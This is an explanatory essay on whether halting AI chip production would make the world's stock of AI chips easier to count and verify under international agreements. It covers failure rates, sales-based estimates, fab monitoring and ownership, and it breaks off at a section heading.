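# Counting and verifying the world's AI chips after a halt in chip production

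## The claim that a halt in chip production would make AI chips easier to count

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of these chips at a time. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by tracking how many chips exist, who holds them, and what the holders do with them.

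Counting the world's AI chips is difficult partly because factories keep making more. If production stopped, the chips already in the world, whether running, idle or in storage (together, the installed base), would be the whole supply, and a fixed stock seems easier to count than a growing one. Inspectors might even be able to count the chips once and then only have to keep that count accurate. No such halt has happened, and the idea's appeal depends on several assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another.

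### What an AI chip is and how one gets made

The best-known AI chips are graphics processors, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own, the TPU, and the Chinese company Huawei sells the Ascend line. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far beyond human ability would wipe out humanity. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and drew about as much power as an average American home. They put the largest AI data centers of that time at hundreds of thousands of chips.

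Chip models differ so much in speed that a bare count means little, so analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip with half that capacity counts as 0.5. But a chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it handles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race toward superhuman AI. It uses 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second. It also allows a second measure that multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, which for the H100 gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of the world's chip stock, uses 8-bit operations.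 The measures give different results for any chip that does not speed up in proportion when the numbers get shorter, so totals from two sources may not be comparable.

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and very few firms can perform each one. A factory called a fab uses lithography machines to print circuits on silicon wafers, which are then cut into dies. A die needs a lot of fast memory close by to do useful AI work, so a packaging plant joins it to stacks of memory from specialised makers to form a working chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processor dies and dominates packaging. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Yudkowsky and Soares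 write that one such machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they expect that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the whole chain.

A war or a blockade over Taiwan is the usual example of an event that could halt chip production. Scher and colleagues write that Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, and they acknowledge that its delicate political position complicates the treaty they propose. The rest are made elsewhere, though, and a blockade of the island would not by itself close those fabs.

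Governments could also stop production on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "it would be simple to stop the production of new AI chips", and that fairly minimal monitoring of a few key suppliers would ensure that nobody built a secret replacement. They present these as first-draft ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt as a worst-case option if tracking each new chip fails. They too think a halt is feasible, because so few plants exist.

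How hard the chips are to count would depend partly on why production stopped. If governments agreed to the halt, they would already be cooperating, and chipmakers could give inspectors access to their records. If a war caused it, the sales records might be inaccessible or lost, and the states that would have to declare their chips to each other might have just been fighting.

### Why an agreement on AI would count chips

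Training an AI model adjusts its internal values through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit computation, which is easier to define and measure.

The amount of computation chips perform is their speed multiplied by how long they run. By the draft's estimate, sixteen H100s would need around a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, while a thousand would reach 10²⁴ in about twelve days. A government that knows the location of every large group of chips therefore knows roughly who could break the rule and how fast. The draft lets groups of up to sixteen H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, stay outside monitored sites, but larger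 groups must be in declared facilities.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre instead proposes that the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories negotiate limits on computation, and that custodians of the hardware report how much computation they use to an international agency. This proposal also assumes that somebody knows who the custodians are.

A production halt would remove one objection to counting old chips, which is that new ones will soon outnumber them, so an agreement could track only new production. Even without a halt, Scher and colleagues reply, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

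Such an agreement relies mainly on declarations and inspections. A declaration is a state's statement of what it holds, and the first full one is the baseline declaration. Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its large groups of chips, listing their location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. It would then submit an updated register at least every 90 days. An inspection is a visit in which outsiders compare the declaration with what is physically there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips in a data center and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Some treaties also allow a state to request a challenge inspection at a site where it suspects a violation.

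Counting the chips a state has declared doesn't show whether it declared all of them. Similarly, a customs officer who searches a suitcase can confirm that it holds the two bottles of wine the traveller declared, but not that there are no more bottles in the traveller's coat. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. For AI chips, a declaration is correct if the chips on it exist and are as described, and complete if it leaves no chips out.

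The second is much harder to establish, because inspectors have to show that something is absent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, draws a similar distinction for the use of chips. It separates checking declared uses from showing that no undeclared use exists. The paper considers two forms of undeclared use. Known data centers may run unreported work, and a state may have data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that nobody else knows about. A production halt matters mainly for the facilities and chips that are unknown to others, and would do little to reveal what a known data center is computing.

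No diplomatic agreement on counting chips exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on a dialogue, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected an exchange on testing advanced models, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment.

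### The six premises

Nobody appears to have argued the whole claim in print, from the halt to the reliable count. It has to be assembled from parts that different people hold, some of them while rejecting others. Written out, it needs six premises:

1. No new chips join the stock after the halt.
2. Investigators can reconstruct how many chips already exist.
3. The chips sit in places that governments know or can learn.
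4. Inspectors can check the chips that a state declares.
5. Uncounted chips, those that appear in no declaration, are few, or searchers can find them.
6. States have reason to declare truthfully.

Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to making a full argument for this claim. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding hidden capacity. They write that if governments accomplish the second task, the search for hidden chips is necessary only when the agreement begins, because no chips can leak into hiding later. A complete halt would accomplish the second task, but so would tracking every new chip from the fab to a monitored building, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is feasible today. By their reasoning, a halt helps only because it keeps chips from escaping control, and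 stopping the fabs is a very expensive way to achieve that.

They also do not conclude that counting would become easy. As the amount of computation needed for a violation shrinks, they expect finding hidden capacity to be the first task to fail. They say a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence. So they come close to accepting the first premise but doubt the fifth. They do not address the sixth, because their analysis covers technical feasibility and does not model how the United States and China would check on each other.

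Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about the third premise. Large data centers and their power lines are visible to satellites, and they think satellite images alone could locate most high-end chips. Missing the rest would be a poor result for a treaty that must cover them too, but Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that states could find every relevant site as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than look for secret buildings, partly because advances in training methods will let many scattered data centers work as one. They would locate the chips at one point in time and monitor them from then on, which works only if governments prevent smuggling. They are most confident about the fourth premise, and say inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states let them in.

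These optimistic parts come from three connected works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. Yudkowsky and Soares drew up their sketch with their own technical governance team. The draft treaty comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher also wrote the report with Thiergart.

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues are openly pessimistic about the sixth premise. They expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they doubt that voluntary submission could give either side enough assurance. They therefore propose that intelligence and police agencies look for chips alongside the declarations. A production halt would give states a further reason to withhold chips, because a state that handed over a chip, or exposed it to possible seizure,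 could not buy another.

Any one of the premises can fail while the others hold. The fabs could be idle under perfect monitoring while a warehouse of chips made in an earlier year is missing from every list. Investigators could know the exact number of chips in the world but not which country some of them are in. Inspectors could confirm every serial number in a declaration that omits a tenth of the holdings.

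The obvious way to estimate the number of uncounted chips is to subtract the declared and verified ones from the total, so any error in the total carries over into the estimate. For example, sales records might show that a hypothetical country bought 1,000 chips, give or take 100. If it declares 950 and inspectors find all 950, between zero and 150 chips are missing from the declaration. If the country had kept buying, the estimate would also have to account for chips that arrived after the records closed. A halt removes that second source of error but leaves the uncertainty of 100 chips either way in the sales records unchanged.

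## Whether the stock of chips would stop changing

A production halt would end most additions to the world's stock of AI chips, though not all of them, and it would do nothing about wear. The bookkeeping is the same as for any inventory:

stock now = stock at the halt + chips finished since − chips failed or scrapped

The stock at the halt is the installed base on the day production stops. The stock would then grow if fabs that the halt did not reach kept making chips, or if packaging plants assembled the dies and memory they still had. It would shrink as chips broke beyond repair or their owners threw them away.

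While the fabs are running, new production is by far the largest change to the stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Between July and September 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Releasing a few hundred thousand chips from a stockpile, or losing a few percent of chips to breakage, makes little difference compared with additions of that size, but after a halt these would be the only changes left.

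### Fabs that would keep running

A war that closed Taiwan's fabs would stop production of the great majority of new AI chips. According to the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processor dies, and most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run.

China has the clearest alternative source. SMIC, its leading contract chipmaker, fabricates Huawei's Ascend dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre generation or better (smaller numbers mean denser circuits) at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Only a small share of these wafers becomes AI dies. Large dies are more likely to contain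 a defect, and SMIC's yield, the fraction of dies that work, was reportedly below 50% on this generation, compared with 90% at TSMC (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could still make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them.

Limited memory supply keeps the real number far lower. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. About 510,000 of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled. The other 990,000 or so use memory that Chinese firms can make. Each has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so China could keep adding about 500,000 H100-equivalents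 a year without Taiwan or imported memory. That is about 2% of Nvidia's 2026 output, but it would all be in one country, and the other parties to an agreement would probably care more about that than about the total.

In South Korea, Samsung makes advanced processor dies as well as memory. In the United States, TSMC runs a fab in Arizona and Intel has its own plants. Their AI output is much harder to estimate than Huawei's. TSMC's 90 percent share leaves about a tenth of the market for advanced dies to all other firms combined, and part of that is phone and computer processors. Arizona's dies also need advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates, so without Taiwan the American fabs might make good dies but have too few places to package them.

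The loss of Taiwan could even increase production in China. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind used in most AI chips. Nvidia would have little use for it without dies from TSMC. Chinese fabs, meanwhile, can make more dies than China has memory for. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million of its 910C chips in 2026, instead of 300,000, if it had enough memory for every die. American export controls forbid selling this memory to China, so any increase in Chinese production would depend largely on whether governments still enforced them after a blockade.

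### Dies, memory and chips that are almost finished

A chip takes months to make, so chips would keep arriving after the last wafer enters a fab. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, and that TSMC needs around three for similar generations. At Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output, three months of production is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. A treaty would have to say whether the plants may finish the chips already in production. If they may not, someone would have to guard the unfinished wafers.

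Stockpiled parts can last much longer than that. Huawei obtained dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, partly through the chip firm Sophgo. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million, while Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of over 2 million. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, so the two estimates differ by up to 450,000 chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up these dies within nine months.

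Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Epoch AI expected this stockpile to run out during 2026, so it would add little to the count after a halt that began now. The buying spree is more useful as a precedent. Patel and colleagues blame it on the American government and the press, which had signalled the restrictions for months. Governments negotiating a production halt would probably give even more warning, and every chipmaker would have a reason to run its plants at full capacity and build up its stocks before the deadline.

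Shutting down the makers of high-bandwidth memory would not close this gap. In 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. Huawei then designed the 950PR, which probably uses a slower and more common type of memory, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 of them. The notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring high-bandwidth memory production as a start and recognising AI chips partly by how much of this memory they carry. Neither check would catch the 950PR, but inspectors could still watch the fabs that make its dies.

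Some parts go unused because of politics. Nvidia ended production of the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules, after Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying it. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* describes thousands of finished dies lying unused at Amkor, a packaging company. It puts the number of chips stranded by the ban at 700,000, which is how many Nvidia had promised its Chinese customers, and it isn't clear how many existed as complete chips. Any dies at Amkor could become working chips without a fab restarting. A register of finished chips would not include them, so a halt agreement would also need a count of loose dies and memory stacks at packaging plants.

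### How fast chips fail

In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about 7% of all the Nvidia computing capacity ever installed had been lost, or up to 27% on pessimistic assumptions. The 7% figure depends on the stock being young, since most chips had been running for only a year or two and had had little time to break.

The yearly failure rate behind these figures can be estimated by assuming that shipments grow at a steady rate g and that chips of every age fail at the same rate λ. Shipments t years ago were e^(−gt) times today's, and a share e^(−λt) of those chips still works. Summing over all ages gives totals proportional to 1/g for all chips ever shipped and 1/(g + λ) for those still working, so the surviving share is g/(g + λ). Epoch AI found that Nvidia's total computing power was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, which makes g about 0.83. A loss of 7% then means that about 6%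 of chips fail each year, and a loss of 27% means that about a quarter do.

Without new shipments to offset failures, the stock would shrink by about 12% in the two years after a halt at the lower failure rate, and by about 44% at the higher one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does not subtract retired chips, because growth makes their effect on the total small. That is reasonable for 2026 but would become unreasonable soon after a halt.

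Real chips may not fail at a constant rate. In Epoch AI's data, the computing power of Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100 from 2020, fell by about 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. That suggests losses speed up with age. But the older Volta generation lost about a quarter of its computing power between late 2022 and mid-2023 and then none during 2024, so the data are inconclusive.

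Newer figures don't narrow the range much. A December 2025 report on SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. *Could GPU hardware failures limit AI training scaling*, by the blogger panilya, describes a training run for Meta's Llama models on 16,000 GPUs that had more than 400 hardware failures in 54 days. If each failure had permanently disabled a chip, the annual rate would be about 17%, but the failures include disconnections and network faults, and a technician can often get a chip working again with a restart or a new cable. Both rates are therefore better read as upper limits on permanent loss in that kind of use.

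The evidence that chips last a long time is mostly anecdotal. Sean Goedecke, another blogger, notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, and that Google has claimed to run eight-year-old TPUs at full load. He also quotes an anonymous commenter whose university cluster lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, which is less than 4% a year. Cloud companies have an interest in saying that their hardware lasts, since a longer life makes their accounts look better.

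Much of the public argument over AI chip lifespans concerns how long a chip is worth keeping when better ones are for sale. SpaceDaily reports that critics such as the investor Michael Burry give AI chips two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) reports an analyst's view that older chips still do useful work and lose value slowly. Owners normally scrap working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. After a halt there would be nothing newer to buy, so owners would keep old chips running until they broke, and scrapping would fall well below today's level.

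Owners would also repair more hardware. Many faults lie in the power supply, the cooling or the circuit board around the chip, and a technician can replace those parts or build one working server out of two broken ones. A fault inside the package is much harder to fix, because thousands of tiny wires join the processor to its memory. Even dead packages have some value, though. Patel and colleagues describe firms that shipped non-functional chips with high-bandwidth memory into China, presumably so that the buyers could recover the memory. Inspectors should therefore be wary when a declaration lists a chip as scrapped, unless someone can produce the broken chip.

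Gaming cards could also add to the supply. They do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips but have ordinary graphics memory and weaker links between cards, so they suit small jobs and running finished models better than large training runs. Epoch AI likens Huawei's 950PR to an Nvidia workstation card with this kind of memory, which suggests that such cards can do serious AI work. Goedecke adds that cards used for years to mine cryptocurrency still seem to work. If fabs kept making gaming processors during a halt, owners short of AI chips could buy them for AI work, and the world's AI capacity would grow without anyone breaking the rule against making AI chips.

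### Two years after a hypothetical halt

How much these changes matter depends on the numbers, so it helps to work through a case. Assume that 40 million H100-equivalents exist on the day of the halt. That is roughly the total of more than 15 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave in January 2026, plus Nvidia's estimated output for the year. Assume also that:

- every fab outside China stops starting new wafers but finishes those in progress, which adds 6 million H100-equivalents shortly after the halt;
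- Chinese plants keep producing 500,000 a year from domestic parts, and nobody has a stockpile of dies or memory;
- all chips fail or go to scrap at the same yearly rate, whatever their age.

The additions total 7 million over two years. The losses depend on which failure rate is right. The table is in millions of H100-equivalents and uses failure rates of 4% (the university cluster), 9% (the figure attributed to Meta) and 25% (Epoch AI's pessimistic case).

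| Lost each year | Stock at the halt | Finished since | Failed or scrapped | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 7 | 4 | 43 |
| 9% | 40 | 7 | 8 | 39 |
| 25% | 40 | 7 | 20 | 27 |

At 9% a year, the total hardly changes. If 7 million chips arrived and 8 million were lost, the count would fall only from 40 million to 39 million, and an inspector might conclude that little had happened. Inspectors can't detect new production from the total if losses offset it, so they would have to compare lists of individual chips.

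Uncertainty about failure rates could also help owners hide chips. If the true rate were 4% and governments believed it was 9%, owners could hide about 4 million H100-equivalents by reporting them as broken. The example leaves out repairs and stockpiles, and real losses would vary by model and by how hard owners ran the chips, all of which widens the range.

### Checking that the fabs have stopped

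Making sure that no new chips appear is the easier part. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate how ready the tools for a moratorium on chip production are. They give the highest rating, meaning no technological hurdles, to verifiably shutting down fabs and watching for new ones. Satellites can photograph the sites, and electricity use is a good second check because a working fab draws a large, steady load day and night. They call the moratorium something "which rival states can independently verify with ease". They propose it mainly to delay dangerous AI, since the hardware needed for it may not exist yet, and they think it could work without any control over existing chips.

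They rate inspections of working fabs and control of manufacturing equipment only "medium", meaning that both would take significant effort. Fabs that make AI dies also make phone processors, and few governments would close them all. If the plants stayed open, inspectors would have to go inside, because satellite images and electricity bills would not show which dies were on the wafers. Even a small amount of cheating could matter. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity.

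Inspectors could also track lithography machines, though this check would be weaker in China. ASML could tell them where each of its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, had gone. SMIC doesn't have these machines and makes its 7-nanometre chips with an older type, printing the same layer in several passes. Patel and colleagues note that export rules still allow some of those older machines into China. An agreement covering SMIC would have to track them as well.

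China's plants are also hard to tell apart. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. American rules restrict one and treat the other as a maker of older chips. Huawei has built a network of companies that aren't on the American restriction list, and some have plants across the street from a listed one. The article is also evidence in favour of monitoring, because Patel and his colleagues found these sites from outside China, using commercial satellite images and company records. They could see the buildings and the bridge between the SMIC fabs, but had to guess what was crossing it. They also point out that foreign suppliers have some power over such plants, and estimate that China's existing fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months" if the United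 States cut off all equipment with American content and its servicing.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because they all come from a few known plants. This is another reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, although they think governments should do both. Inspectors at a packaging plant could record each chip's serial number before it shipped. Makers could also build chips that can confirm their location remotely, although Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

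A halt would end the supply of new chips, for which these methods work best. If governments had access to the plants, they could bring the number of chips finished since the halt close to zero within months. The main doubts would be SMIC and the stockpiles of parts. Losses would remain uncertain unless owners handed over their dead chips. The halt would not make the starting stock any better known, and almost all of those chips would have left the factory before anyone was tracking them.

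## How many AI chips exist and where they are

Nobody publishes a register of the world's AI chips. The companies that design them report revenue and occasionally a round number of units, so outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from revenue. Epoch AI does this for the largest designers, and many of the public figures on the world's stock come from its databases. It built them to help people understand the pace of AI progress. An error of a million chips hardly matters for that purpose, but it would matter a great deal to an inspector who subtracted the declared chips from the world total to estimate how many are undeclared.

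### From revenue to chips

Over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity comes from Nvidia chips, so the Nvidia estimate matters most. The calculation that Epoch AI describes has five steps:

1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data center "compute", meaning chips and the servers around them. It came to about $264 billion between February 2022 and October 2025.
2. Subtract 1% to 5% for software and cloud rental, which Nvidia includes in the same figure.
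3. Split the remainder among chip models, mostly from what Nvidia's executives say when they present their results.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which Epoch AI takes from press reports and analysts, to get a number of chips.
5. Multiply by each model's speed relative to an H100.

Nvidia sold about $11 billion worth of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI's price range for the main Blackwell model is $33,000 to $42,000, which implies sales of 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so together they equal 650,000 to 830,000 H100s.

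Chip prices are uncertain because Nvidia doesn't publish them, big customers pay less than small ones, and Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers. If Epoch AI assumes a price 10% too high, its count comes out about 9% too low. It therefore runs a simulation that repeatedly picks the price, the product split and the other inputs at random from plausible ranges and calculates the number of chips each time. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is the error range.

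The best check on Epoch AI's method came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only 2%, but Epoch AI's Blackwell figure is 15% lower than Huang's. Since each Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100s, Epoch AI's estimate of total computing capacity is about 7% lower. Huang's numbers also have problems. He put revenue from the H100's generation at $100 billion, while Epoch AI gets about $126 billion from Nvidia's quarterly reports, and rounding may explain only part of the gap.

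The other makers disclose less. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's revenue and divides it by a price that it calculates from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. AMD reports its AI chips and its ordinary server processors as one figure. Amazon makes its Trainium chips for its own data centers, so it has no sales to report. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates a total of 2 to 3 million, based on two large Amazon sites that have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them and are assumed to hold about half of the total. Epoch AI called its Trainium estimates its least certain, and now relies mainly on a volume that Amazon has since disclosed.

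### The world total

Epoch AI published a total of over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. By April, its total was about 20 million, with data through the end of 2025.

A halt in chip production at the end of September 2026 would have left the world with around 40 million H100-equivalents, and one at the end of December with around 50 million. Epoch AI, which last updated its sales database on 24 November 2026, reported that month that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that pace, the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would have become about 41 million by the end of September. Adding two thirds of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 (about 15 million) and the TPUs that Broadcom shipped between April and September (about 3 million) to the 2025 total gives 38 million, before counting AMD, Amazon, Huawei and the first quarter's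 TPUs.

The error range for the total of 40 million H100-equivalents is harder to state. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% ranges reach about 1.5 times above and below the estimate, but those ranges are for single chip models in single periods. The range for the total is narrower than the 27 to 60 million this would imply, because errors in different models partly cancel. The ranges for the H100 and H200 are also tighter. For July to September 2024, the estimate is 791,000 chips, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. But a mistake about Nvidia's average price would push every quarter's estimate in the same direction, and adding up more quarters wouldn't cancel it. If the total were off by 15%, like the Blackwell figure, the error would be 6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times the capacity of the world's largest data center.

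The total also leaves out some chips because Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most of the others, and they exclude smaller makers, gaming cards and chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. Sales have grown so fast that the older chips add little capacity, but the parties to an agreement would still have to decide whether to count them.

### Errors and disagreements

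In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its separate database of chip owners. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once among the unnamed owners that it groups as "Other". Removing the duplicates cut the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, and brought it into line with the sales database. A 5% error is small for research of this kind, but 1 million H100-equivalents is about as much as Epoch AI estimated at the time that all Chinese companies owned together.

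Estimates of Chinese production disagree by much more. You et al. collected figures for how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. The US Commerce Department gave 200,000, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and SemiAnalysis about 805,000. The Commerce Department's figure may leave out the many Ascends that contained TSMC dies or foreign memory. That would explain much of the gap, but it also means that the only government figure of the three lacks a definition of what it counts.

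You et al. settled on about 800,000 Ascend chips because SemiAnalysis had published the most detail. They converted this to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. The range is this narrow only because they had already chosen to rely on SemiAnalysis. If the Commerce Department were right about all Ascends, the total would be at most about 155,000 H100-equivalents, even if every chip were the faster 910C. Epoch AI itself warns in its data table against taking the ranges for Huawei's unit counts too literally.

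China also has AI chip designers other than Huawei. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and politics newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the chips of nine smaller ones, including Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon. The total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 700,000 for Huawei. The nine account for perhaps 1% of the world's stock, and more than a fifth of what China had made for itself. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon to its database, but most of the others are still missing from it.

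### Whose records would help

Shipping records from the makers would resolve most of this uncertainty. Nvidia's would matter most for the world total, followed by Google's or Broadcom's, because estimates of the TPUs that Google owned at the end of 2025 range from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's records would change the world total very little, but American negotiators would probably want them most.

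A rival state would have reason to doubt all of them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are American companies, and China would be relying on them to say how many chips America has. The United States would be in the same position with Huawei. A company could leave out some of its sales because its government told it to, or because it had broken export rules and wanted to hide it.

Records from suppliers in other countries can partly verify chip counts. TSMC knows how many wafers it processed for Nvidia, and the memory makers know how many stacks they shipped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) announced a database that estimates how much processor, memory and packaging capacity each leading designer uses. Hiding a million Nvidia chips would require matching false records at several firms. But these suppliers are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and Beijing may not regard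 them as neutral. No foreign supplier has corresponding records for Ascend chips made from Chinese dies and memory.

Outsiders' estimates based on components can also be badly wrong. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. later estimated that the number was about 2 million.

### Counting chips and counting capacity

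A holder's share of the world's AI chips can be very different from its share of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100-type chips (including the H200, which has more memory) and about 960,000 H20s in 2024. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power, so the H20s amounted to about 144,000 H100-equivalents. They were 26% of these chips but only 5% of the combined capacity.

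The gap would be smaller, or even reversed, for some uses. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models for users, because that work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20's memory is unusually fast. Epoch AI now publishes a second measure for this kind of work, which shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

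A state that declared "one million AI chips" could therefore have 150,000 H100-equivalents if they were H20s, or 2.5 million if they were Blackwells. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by asking for the type of each chip as well as the quantity. The word "chip" also needs a definition. Huang's Blackwell total was 6 million GPUs because he was counting dies, and each Blackwell contains two. The GB200 is a unit of two Blackwell chips and one ordinary processor, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who speak of 50,000 GB200s in Nvidia's large racks usually mean 50,000 Blackwell chips.

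### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Epoch AI published the 71% figure on 14 April 2026, one day before it removed the duplicate Oracle chips. If the calculation used the uncorrected total, the true share is closer to 75%.

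This concentration supports the premise that governments can learn where the chips are, at least for the United States. Five companies under one jurisdiction could account for most of the world's stock, and all of them keep inventories for their own accounting. But the databases don't show what those inventories contain. Epoch AI estimates the five companies' Nvidia purchases from Nvidia's statements that its top customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and each company's total spending on equipment.

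Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use appear mostly under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and others. Microsoft rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out to its own customers, while Meta rents from Google. Technology companies own some data centers jointly with outside investors. American hyperscalers also often build data centers abroad, so a chip that Microsoft owns may be in another country.

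Sales records also include chips that have not yet been installed. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The chip then goes to the final buyer and can wait weeks or months before anyone installs it. A production halt would shrink this gap, because the chips in transit would reach their buyers and no new ones would replace them. After perhaps a year, the lists of sold and installed chips should nearly match.

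### Which countries have them

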